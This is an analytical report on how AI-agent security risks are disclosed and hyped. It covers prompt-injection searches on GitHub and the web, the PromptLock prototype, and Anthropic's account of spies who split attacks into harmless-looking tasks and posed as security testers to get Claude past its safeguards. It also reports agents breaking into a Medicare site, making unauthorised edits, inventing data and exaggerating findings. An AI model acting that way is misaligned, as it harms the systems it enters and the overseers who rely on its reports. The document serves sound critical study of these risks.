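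Researchers have a reason besides sales to seek publicity, because a company can close a private report without anyone else finding out. GitHub closed Guan's report until he used its own code to prove it wrong, and Perplexity had earlier closed one from LayerX. Even when a company accepts a report and pays for it, as all three did here, its users may hear nothing. The bounties totaled $1,937 for work by several people, so money was probably not the main attraction. Guan did gain recognition, and his post mentions that more than 30 news outlets had covered an earlier discovery of his.

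The search for a bigger story may also have affected when users learned of the danger. Anthropic paid Guan in November, and he published in April, after he and his colleagues had extended the attack to two more companies. He had reason to wait for GitHub, which did not settle its report until March. But researchers who are not vendors also benefit from announcing three flaws together.

Guan has no product to sell, which shows most clearly in his advice to give an agent only the tools and keys it needs for its task. Project owners can do this without buying anything. Vendors reporting on Comet had more often recommended the kinds of protection they sold.

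Other companies soon found commercial uses for his work. *They Hacked Claude, Gemini, and Copilot (And No One Told You)* (2026), published by the start-up grith, retold the story beside an invitation to register interest in grith's forthcoming security product for coding agents. In June, Microsoft (2026) publicised a similar flaw that its researchers had found in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which could expose a project's secrets when it read untrusted text on GitHub. This was seven weeks after the reports that Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had published no advisory about Copilot Agent.

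## Claims that AI is running attacks: a withdrawn figure, PromptLock and Anthropic's espionage report

Outsiders could test some of what vendors reported about Comet and MCP by running the software themselves. Claims that criminals or spies are using AI in attacks are harder to check, because the evidence is on victims' computers, in the case files of the firms that help them recover, and in the logs of AI companies. Three such claims became well known in 2025. MIT's business school withdrew the paper behind one, another concerned a university experiment that nobody had used in an attack, and the third depended on the records of the company whose AI the attackers had used.

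### How to get 80%

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In these attacks, criminals use malicious software to lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Two of the paper's four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for assessing cyber risk, and one of them had co-founded the company.

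The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. A table in the paper, which gives yearly totals for ten ransomware gangs, shows where these numbers came from:

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-driven |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
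| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |

The ten figures add up to exactly 2,811, and the eight gangs marked "yes" account for 2,272 of those attacks. The paper presented 2,811 as the number of attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024, but it matches the attacks by these ten gangs in 2024 alone and leaves out every other gang. The table's heading also describes all ten as "AI associated", which would have made the share 100%. The percentage therefore depended on which gangs the paper listed and which of those it marked "yes".

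The paper also classified gangs rather than individual attacks. It counted all 815 of LockBit's attacks because it had classified the gang as using AI, and it would have done so even if members had used a chatbot only to translate a ransom note. Techzine reported specialists' objection that it was unclear how its authors knew AI had been involved at all. The paper's source for Akira was a web page whose title warned that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the 314 Akira attacks it counted took place the year before. The evidence for FunkSec was better, because the vendor Check Point had reported on that gang's apparent use of AI, but FunkSec carried out fewer than 3% of the attacks.

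Some of the examples were wrong. Siegel and colleagues described WannaCry, the ransomware that spread in 2017 through a known Windows flaw, as an AI-powered attack. They also credited the older malware Emotet with "AI-like features".

### How the claim spread and collapsed

The wording became stronger as people repeated the claim. The body of the paper attributed 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while its summary said that AI "drives" the attacks. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* held AI responsible for "automating over 80% of ransomware operations" with minimal human oversight. Using AI for some part of an attack is very different from having AI carry it out, and the data could not establish even that gangs using AI were behind 80.83% of attacks. Safe Security's page then described the company's risk management platform and ended with an offer of a demonstration.

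MIT's name probably helped the claim spread further than Safe Security could have spread it alone. In September 2025, the trade site SecureWorld published *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), which said the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive, real-world data.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and incident responder, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes his objection that it said, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware gang was using AI. He said he monitored many of these gangs and knew the claim was untrue. He also pointed out that Emotet had not existed for years. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology.

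According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont said that attackers usually got in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment at the edge of a network, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He had good grounds for rejecting the paper, but his claim about generative AI ransomware was too sweeping. Two months earlier, SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* had reported that criminals were already using AI in file encryption and extortion.

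MIT Sloan removed the paper in early November, about seven months after its publication date, and left a note that the authors were updating it. Siegel told reporters that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point implies that the paper had not measured AI use, which is hard to reconcile with its subtitle's claim that 80% of ransomware attacks are AI-driven.

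The school also rewrote its article about the research. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note about the removal and no longer mentions the 80% figure. It still recommends the paper's three kinds of defence, which may be good advice, but the figure had been the main reason for urgency.

### How one answer becomes $10 billion

The 80% figure came from a list of attacks, but estimates of what cybercrime costs often come from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why these surveys can mislead even when researchers choose their sample carefully.

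Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime last year and use the answers to estimate the losses of 200 million adults. Each person in the sample stands for 200,000 others, so the researchers multiply every reported dollar by 200,000. If one person reports losing $50,000, that answer alone adds this much to the national total:

(200,000,000 ÷ 1,000) × $50,000 = $10 billion

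Whether the person lied, misremembered or really lost the money, the estimate counts one answer as the experience of 200,000 people. A larger sample reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Schneier's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* quotes a version of the example with 5,000 respondents, in which one false claim of $25,000 still adds $1 billion to the estimate.

Such errors do not cancel out the way they roughly do in a survey of height, because nobody can report a loss below zero to balance an exaggerated one. Losses are also very uneven. A 2007 survey of phishing by the research firm Gartner found a median loss of $200 but a mean of $857, because a few large answers pulled up the average. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two of about 5,000 answers because they looked wrong. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate,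 roughly tripling it.

Surveys can also overstate how common rare crimes are. If 1% of companies have suffered a certain kind of attack and 2% of the others wrongly believe they have, the survey will find about 3%, and asking more companies will not correct the error. Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which sells security products and could have benefited from alarming figures, so they were not arguing in their employer's obvious interest.

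A survey of losses from AI-run attacks would have all these problems. In addition, the victim of a convincing phishing email usually cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. The median loss and the number of people who reported a loss would help readers judge such a survey, but most of the cybercrime surveys that Florêncio and Herley examined gave only an average or a total.

### PromptLock

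On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security vendor ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

PromptLock contained plain-language instructions that it sent to a language model while running, and the model wrote the code to search, copy or encrypt files. Most ransomware arrives with its harmful code already written. PromptLock's code could differ each time, which would make it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

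PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University (NYU). According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal without clearly marking it as academic work. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, says ESET learned of PromptLock's origin two days after its announcement. ESET dated its correction 3 September, a week after the press release.

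*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the researchers' program, which studied the computer, picked out sensitive files, chose whether to encrypt, copy or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note that referred to the victim's own documents. It used AI models that anyone can download, partly because commercial providers would have blocked the requests or suspended the account. The researchers phrased each request as a legitimate task and never showed a model the whole plan, but they used no special technique for getting around its safeguards. The models usually complied but sometimes refused.

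The demonstration was serious but covered only the middle of an attack. The researchers assumed that the program was already on the victim's machine and could reach a language model. They did not try to break in, spread to other computers, gain extra privileges, hide from security software or negotiate a payment. A criminal gang would still have needed another way to do most of these things.

ESET got a good deal right. It described the mechanism correctly, and its first announcement already called PromptLock a proof of concept. A longer post by ESET (2025) added that nobody had seen it in actual attacks. ESET also noted that the instructions included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, which was odd because criminals would normally want the ransom themselves. ESET published digital fingerprints of seven samples so other researchers could look up the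 same files and check its analysis.

The company was less restrained in its press release, where it called the threat "very real" and said the discovery might mark a turning point in how cybercriminals operate, although no cybercriminal had been involved. Readers who saw only the headline would have assumed that a gang had made the program.

ESET put its correction at the top of the post, named the NYU paper and left the original text below. This was more useful than MIT Sloan's removal of its paper, because readers could see both the original claim and what had changed. But ESET maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware", and its press release carries no correction. The claim is true only if "ransomware" includes programs that can lock files for ransom but that nobody has used for extortion. Raz and colleagues had a similar interest in being first, since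 they called their own work the first research prototype of its kind.

### Anthropic's account of a spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to do most of the work of breaking into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It detected the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

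The attackers had built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the NYU researchers had exploited the same weakness. Claude reached its tools through MCP, and most were ordinary open-source programs for testing security.

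A person selected the target, and Claude mapped its network and looked for weaknesses. People reviewed the findings and decided whether to break in. Claude then collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the use of the passwords and made the final choice of what to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work, with people contributing 10% to 20% of the total effort. It based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, which peaked at several operations per second. No person works that fast, so the pace is good evidence of automation, but it does not show how much judgement Claude exercised.

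It is also unclear what the percentages measure. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of copying a database, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the time is only about 3% to 5%. Anthropic may have included the effort of choosing targets and starting the campaign, or counted tasks instead of hours. Any of these measures would give little weight to a person's brief decision to go ahead, although the attack could not have continued without it.

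Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic would have had little reason to report these errors if it only wanted to make its model sound formidable.

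### What defenders could check

When security vendors report a hacking campaign, they usually publish traces that other organisations can search for, such as network addresses the attackers used or fingerprints of their files. Anthropic published none, although ESET had published some for PromptLock, which had never been used in an attack. Anthropic also did not name any victims or identify the products whose flaws Claude had exploited. A security manager who read the report still could not check whether GTG-1002 had been in their company's network.

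Some of the omissions have reasonable explanations. Victims rarely want publicity, and attackers who use common tools leave few distinctive traces. Anthropic said it had shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. But it could have published some technical details without identifying victims, and it did not explain why it published none.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, now has an entry for the campaign. The entry describes the attackers as a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. It otherwise follows Anthropic's account closely, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

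Some of the trade press supported the sceptical view. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, warned that the 80% paper and a second recent report might have made AI seem a more powerful weapon than it was, and advised security teams to focus on proven threats.

The advisory firm Forrester thought the scepticism had gone too far. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* argued that dismissing such reports as hype "creates blind spots", because only the companies that run the models can see how attackers use them. The victim of an intrusion might find a stolen password in use but have no way of knowing that an AI agent had tried it. Forrester also complained that people expected AI companies' reports to match those of the best security vendors.

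Forrester was right that Anthropic's logs are valuable and that nobody else has them, which is also why readers need some way to check what Anthropic says about them. The report gave security teams good reason to prepare for faster attacks, but it did not help them find one that had already happened.

Forrester was less persuasive when it suggested that security managers use such disclosures as "ammo" to get larger budgets. Company directors are even less able than security staff to judge an unverifiable report. Forrester advises these managers, and its article ends by inviting clients to schedule a session.

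### AI companies that sell security

Forrester accepted that the AI companies' reports were partly marketing, since businesses are more likely to buy AI from a company that can show it catches abuse. It also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "are not cybersecurity vendors", though that distinction has since become hard to maintain.

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a startup that helps large businesses find and fix security problems in AI models during development. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI would add Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, a platform where organisations build and manage agents. The companies did not disclose the price. Established security vendors had already bought Aim and several similar startups, but OpenAI also makes the agents that need protecting. Anthropic already offered tools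 that search code for security flaws, including the one that Aonan Guan turned against its users.

This gives AI companies an unusual mix of incentives when they report attacks. News that spies have used Claude may worry customers and regulators, but it also advertises what Claude can do. In its espionage report, Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models despite such misuse because their abilities are also crucial for defence. It urged security teams to experiment with AI for detecting and responding to threats.

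That advice may well be correct, and Anthropic's investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. But it directs readers towards the kind of product Anthropic sells, much as Guardio and Zenity directed readers towards their own kinds of product after finding flaws in Comet. When an AI company reports misuse of its own model, no other company has the records needed to contradict it, whereas Perplexity could dispute SquareX's claims about Comet because it knew its own product.

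### Evidence from 2026

The doubts raised in 2025 are a poor guide to what attackers can do at the end of 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report, *Countering misuse of AI*. Malpedia, a research catalogue of malware hosted by Germany's Fraunhofer institute, links that report to 37 group labels of the kind Anthropic gave GTG-1002, the only group its espionage report concerned.

The list shows that Anthropic was tracking misuse by many groups, so GTG-1002 can no longer represent the whole problem. It does not show that AI-run break-ins had become 37 times as common. Misuse can include fraud or propaganda as well as hacking, and Anthropic had said in 2025 that it was improving its detection. A company that looks harder will find more misuse, just as people found more flaws in OpenSSL when they looked harder after Heartbleed.

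The evidence is clearer that AI has changed the supply of flaws to attack, and that change is why Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their disclosure deadlines in late 2026. Attackers can now also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch, so an organisation that takes weeks to install an update is in more danger than it was when Beaumont criticised the MIT paper.

Beaumont's list of how attackers get in could remain accurate even if AI agents take over more of the attacking from people. Agents can also try stolen passwords and attack unpatched equipment, and Claude tried stolen passwords for GTG-1002, so investigators may keep recording the same causes. The invented passwords that slowed GTG-1002 were a fault of the models available in 2025, and later models are much more capable.

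No reliable percentage has replaced the withdrawn 80%. Calculating one would require matching the break-ins that incident responders investigate with the accounts that AI companies ban, but responders and AI companies keep separate records. Even that would miss attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines, as the NYU researchers did, because no AI company would have a log of their prompts.

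## Which agent risks get attention and which do not

EchoLeak, CometJacking, and Comment and Control all depended on an outsider hijacking an agent. Agents can also do harm without an outsider's involvement, for example by giving false advice, treating people unfairly, or getting into a computer system that nobody asked them to enter. Security vendors have less reason to look for this kind of harm, and many AI companies do not accept reports of it as security flaws.

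### What AI companies accept as a flaw

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh examined what 264 AI companies tell people who want to report a problem. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines for each company's reporting rules. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems.

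The researchers also counted how often the rules accepted or excluded each type of problem:

| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

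The paper's 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection represents only 10 of 14 mentions, and most of the 264 companies did not mention prompt injection. A company may still act on a problem that its policy leaves out. The maker of Cursor, for example, fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy did not refer to AI.

The companies gave some good reasons for their exclusions. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. By contrast, a hijacked mail assistant harms someone other than the attacker, and the company can usually do something about it. OpenAI argued that false or harmful answers are not "standalone vulnerabilities" and take long research to solve. That is a sensible reason to keep them out of a bug bounty, but excluding them leaves outsiders with little reward for investigating them. Eight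 companies accepted such reports through a separate channel but did not pay for them.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%. These two categories total 41%, although the paper's introduction states that most public incidents concern content safety. Attacks, security flaws and unreliable performance together made up 29%. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about content safety. Academics at the main security conferences had also concentrated on technical attacks, which is less surprising because such attacks are the subject of those conferences.

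The comparison is weak evidence about agents, because the incidents end in December 2024, before most of the products in the agent disclosures existed. The database also relies on news reports and public submissions, which are more likely to include a chatbot's offensive answer, which is easy to notice and write about, than a security flaw that a company fixes quietly. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The 41% is a share of reported harm, and the share of all harm could be quite different.

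### Victims who cannot pay

Security vendors can publish a flaw whether or not a bounty covers it, so their choices also affect which risks get attention. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) studied such choices in an older field, public reporting on targeted hacking. They collected 700 reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, which includes journalists, activists and charities, and only 22 made such attacks their main subject.

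The three researchers attributed this to the reports' purpose. A free public report advertises a firm's paid services, so the firm prefers to write about new techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers. Charities make poor customers because they rarely have money for expensive protection, and poor material for a report because simple methods are often enough to break into their systems.

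Nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society, so the 13% does not prove bias. The researchers' case study of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, provides better evidence. Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs, reported that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign. SecureWorks, a commercial firm with no connection to Deibert, put the share at 36% in another. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority.

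Marketing may not be the only reason vendors underreport attacks on charities. Vendors learn about many attacks from their customers' computers, so they could miss attacks on charities without deciding to ignore them. Maschmeyer and colleagues concede that counting reports cannot establish why firms wrote them, and that the independent centres are biased towards civil society.

Some of this mechanism carries over to agents. Vendors have mostly examined products from famous companies, they like to claim a new technique, and several have stressed the danger to business files. But an agent disclosure usually describes a demonstration, so the vendor has no real victim or attacker to select. The benefits also spread further. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, it protected small charities that used Copilot as well as banks. A report on hackers who target banks would have helped the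 charities much less.

With agents, vendors are therefore more likely to neglect certain kinds of harm than certain kinds of victim. A vendor can sell a company a filter for hostile emails, but protection against an agent that gives tenants wrong advice about their benefits is harder to sell, especially since the tenants would not be the ones buying it. This may change as more vendors sell tools that monitor everything an agent does, which could also catch mistakes. Nobody seems to have repeated the 700-report count for agents, so it is still unclear how far the pattern holds.

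### Agent flaws in the CVE list

One way to estimate agent risk is to count published software vulnerabilities (CVEs), as Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues did for the security vendor Trend Micro in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. They sorted 330,239 CVEs, first by keyword and then with a language model, and found 74 flaws in agents from 2024 and 263 from 2025. The count more than tripled, but agents still accounted for only 12% of AI flaws in 2025 and about half of one percent of all CVEs that year. From 2018 to 2025, more than half of what the report counted as AI flaws were in graphics chips, their drivers and similar products.

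The number of CVEs depends heavily on how hard people look, as it did with OpenSSL after Heartbleed. The report's total for AI rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, a jump the researchers call "artificial" because Google's audit of one program, TensorFlow, caused it. They consider the 2025 increase genuine because it covers many kinds of product. But far more people were examining agents in 2025 than a year earlier, and Trend Micro encouraged the search for AI flaws by adding an AI infrastructure category to its hacking contest, Pwn2Own, that year. The researchers themselves predict that this sort of attention will lead to more discoveries.

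The sorting also seems imperfect. The report counts 102 flaws in MCP servers, 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven would have to predate 2024, but Anthropic did not introduce MCP until November of that year. Either the language model miscategorized some flaws or the yearly figures are wrong. Seven errors would matter little in a total of 6,086, but they are a reason to treat the smaller categories with some caution.

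Girnus and colleagues conclude from the changing mix of flaws that attackers are following AI into everyday business use. But CVEs record where people found weaknesses, not where attacks happened, so they cannot support that conclusion. The list also omits flaws that never got a CVE identifier, such as those in Comment and Control.

### Prompt injection outside demonstrations

In 2026, four groups published searches for real prompt injections. Google announced in April that it had scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, covered part of the same archive, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined résumés from the recruitment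 company hireEZ. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), published in November, reported a search of GitHub.

| Study | What it covered | Instructions or hidden text aimed at AI | Clearly hostile cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each | No total published | "A small number" sought to steal data |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 15,387 | 13 sought to steal data |
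| Zhang and colleagues | About 200,000 résumés | About 1% of résumés | Not counted separately |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 2,281 | 43 attacks on other people's agents |

Prompt injection attacks are hard to count because many web pages discuss the technique. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for phrases typical of these attacks and checked the 123 best candidates by hand. Of these, 116 were false alarms, including security reports that quoted an attack. The researchers then searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives, and sorted the results with language models before reviewing them manually. This search would have missed attacks in visible text, such as Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool, which he put in the title of a pull request.

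Most of the instructions were not attacks on users. Site owners had written nearly four-fifths of those found on the web. Many wanted to stop AI companies from copying their pages, or to spoil the copies. The most common template told the AI to return random numbers. On GitHub, two-thirds of the findings were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Google found pranks and attempts to promote businesses in AI search results. It also found a few commands to delete a reader's files, but thought these commands were unlikely to work.

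The 43 attacks on GitHub are about one in 3.3 million items, but some were carefully prepared. In about a fifth of them, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, so they must have studied the project first. In July 2026, somebody posted what looked like an ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that sorts duplicate reports to copy an access key to a place where a later step might reveal it. Whoever posted it could have been a criminal or someone hoping for a bounty. Guan had published a similar attack on Google's GitHub tool three months earlier.

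Most attempts would have failed. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model followed 19% of them, and none once the researchers removed the hidden comments. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models and found that models followed an instruction from a web page in at most 8% of them. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the model received the page with its structure intact. These tests are reassuring about the crude attempts now on the web but less informative about a patient attacker, since Aim found a way past the four protections it faced.

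Job applicants seem to use hidden text far more often than hackers do. Hiding text takes almost no skill, and an applicant who fools a screening program with it may get an interview. More than 90% of the hidden passages that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction, so many may have just listed qualifications. The people harmed include employers and honest applicants, who do not buy security products as applicants.

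There are signs of growth, but the figures are easy to misread. Google reported a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not publish the number it started from. On GitHub, the rate of hidden text aimed at AI more than doubled in four months, largely because projects were leaving more notes for their own agents. None of the four searches covered private email, where an attack like EchoLeak would take place. Only mail providers, their customers and the vendors that protect them could count such attacks.

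### When there is no attacker

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). No outsider is known to have hijacked the agent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

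The Australian public heard about OpenAI's Medicare breach in September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, described officials as furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose it. Some of the delay may have been the government's own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra.

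An earlier case became public against OpenAI's wishes. From mid-May, its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site about programming. OpenAI knew about the edits for weeks before outside researchers published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared." The researchers could document the edits because the wiki was public, but they could not have documented an agent's actions inside a company's private files.

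OpenAI then adopted a framework for reporting such events, covering unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, on 16 September it published six cases from training or testing in which models hid mistakes, invented data or acted without permission. It published four more in October, bringing the total to 19. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

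The nineteen cases are the ones that one company found and chose to publish. Another company with no published cases might have safer agents, poorer monitoring or less interest in disclosure. The count also can't be converted into a rate, because it is given without the number of tasks the agents performed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, searched more than 180,000 AI transcripts that people had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 incidents related to "scheming", such as deceiving a user. The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over those six months, which OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* presents as evidence that agents were misbehaving more. The rise could also mean that more people were using agents and posting what went wrong. People share a conversation because something odd happened in it, so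 these transcripts cannot show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

These figures can't be used to rank the risks because they count different things. The 263 CVEs are discovered weaknesses, most of which may never have hurt anyone. The 43 GitHub attacks are attempts, while OpenAI's 19 cases are things its models did, some only in tests. Still, the Medicare breach affected a real government system, while none of the well-known disclosures about Copilot, Comet or GitHub's agents has a known victim.

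The press covered the breach once it was public, but no outsider has both the access and the motive to find harm that an agent causes on its own. The evidence is usually in the logs of the company that made the agent or the organisation it harmed, and neither gains much from the publicity. By contrast, a security vendor can buy or download an agent, attack it, and publish the results even if the platform company objects.

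### How headlines changed two findings

Microsoft is both a platform company and a security vendor. In June 2026 its researchers publicised AutoJack, a flaw in Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio, an experimental program for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). If an agent on the same computer opened a hostile web page, the page could make AutoGen Studio start any program the attacker chose. This worked because AutoGen Studio trusted requests from its own computer, including those from the agent's browser. It also started whatever program a request named, much like the MCP products that OX had examined.

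The researchers had built the demonstration themselves, and the developers had already corrected the code. But TechRadar's headline, *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads*, sounds like a report of attacks in progress. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running a program on somebody else's machine.) The article itself explains that Microsoft found the problem before it reached regular users.

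The Hacker News (2026) checked more closely and found an error that understated the risk. Microsoft had said the vulnerable part was never in a release on PyPI, the site from which programmers download Python software, but the reporters downloaded two test versions from PyPI and found it in both. Few people were at risk because the standard installation skips test versions, but those who had chosen one needed to know. Microsoft's post also recommended more than a dozen of its own products and features.

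Google's findings from its search of the web changed in a similar way when they were reported. Google had found mostly pranks and experiments by individual website owners, and it had not examined any company's agents. AI News (2026) nevertheless wrote that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". SecurityWeek more carefully described the research as an attempt to find out how much people were exploiting these weaknesses. Google had contributed to the alarm by predicting that attacks would soon grow in scale and complexity, but that reasonable forecast was much weaker than what AI News reported as present fact.

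### The 17,000 people behind Moltbook

Vendors can also make a frightening story less frightening. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in January 2026 because the agents on it appeared to be organising themselves. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. The site claimed to have 1.5 million registered agents.

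Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security vendor, found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that only about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a simple program, or post while pretending to be an agent. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Fortune (2026) wrote that this finding alone "could puncture the mythos" around the site.

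The database was good evidence about the number of owners, but weaker evidence about who wrote the posts. One person can own 88 agents that really do run on language models, and Wiz showed that people could fake posts but did not measure how many did. Wiz ruled out the idea that 1.5 million independent agents had joined, but did not establish how much the real agents were doing on their own.

The same disclosure also showed that outsiders could read private messages and the access keys of all 1.5 million agents. They could also change posts that other agents would read, which would have been an easy way to spread prompt injections. The cause was an ordinary mistake in the database settings. Wiz sells tools that find mistakes in cloud systems, so it didn't need the agents to seem autonomous, and its post ended by offering a demonstration. The company contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the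 evening of 31 January, and the last fix was in place about three hours later. Wiz credited another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, with finding the flaw independently.

### What is known about perception

Disclosures and headlines show what people could have read but don't show what they came to believe. No known study isolates security vendors' effect on perceptions of agent risk, and the indirect evidence differs for security staff, the general public and policymakers.

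Security staff have the most contact with vendors and probably the most reason to distrust them. Wysopal's remark about branded flaws is about what companies fix first, which may not be what their staff consider most dangerous. Forrester expects AI companies' reports to help security managers win larger budgets, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. A useful study would ask security managers to rank agent risks before and after a major disclosure, then compare any change with the change for a similar flaw that got no publicity.

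There is even less evidence about the general public, because nobody seems to have run a survey about an agent flaw like the one Pew ran about Heartbleed. Pollsters tend to ask whether people are worried about AI in general. Someone who says yes may be thinking of jobs, faked videos or a film, and may never have heard of prompt injection. A high level of concern in such a poll therefore cannot be attributed to vendors.

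Researchers could test part of the question at little cost. They could show one group the TechRadar headline about AutoJack, another the headline with the article, and a third neither, then ask everyone whether criminals are attacking AI agents. That would measure the effect of one headline on one day. Months of similar headlines might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing them.

Vendors' findings have reached official records, including the OECD's entries on Copilot and the Spanish and Emirati notices about Gemini CLI. These records do not establish that any policymaker read the findings or changed a policy because of them.

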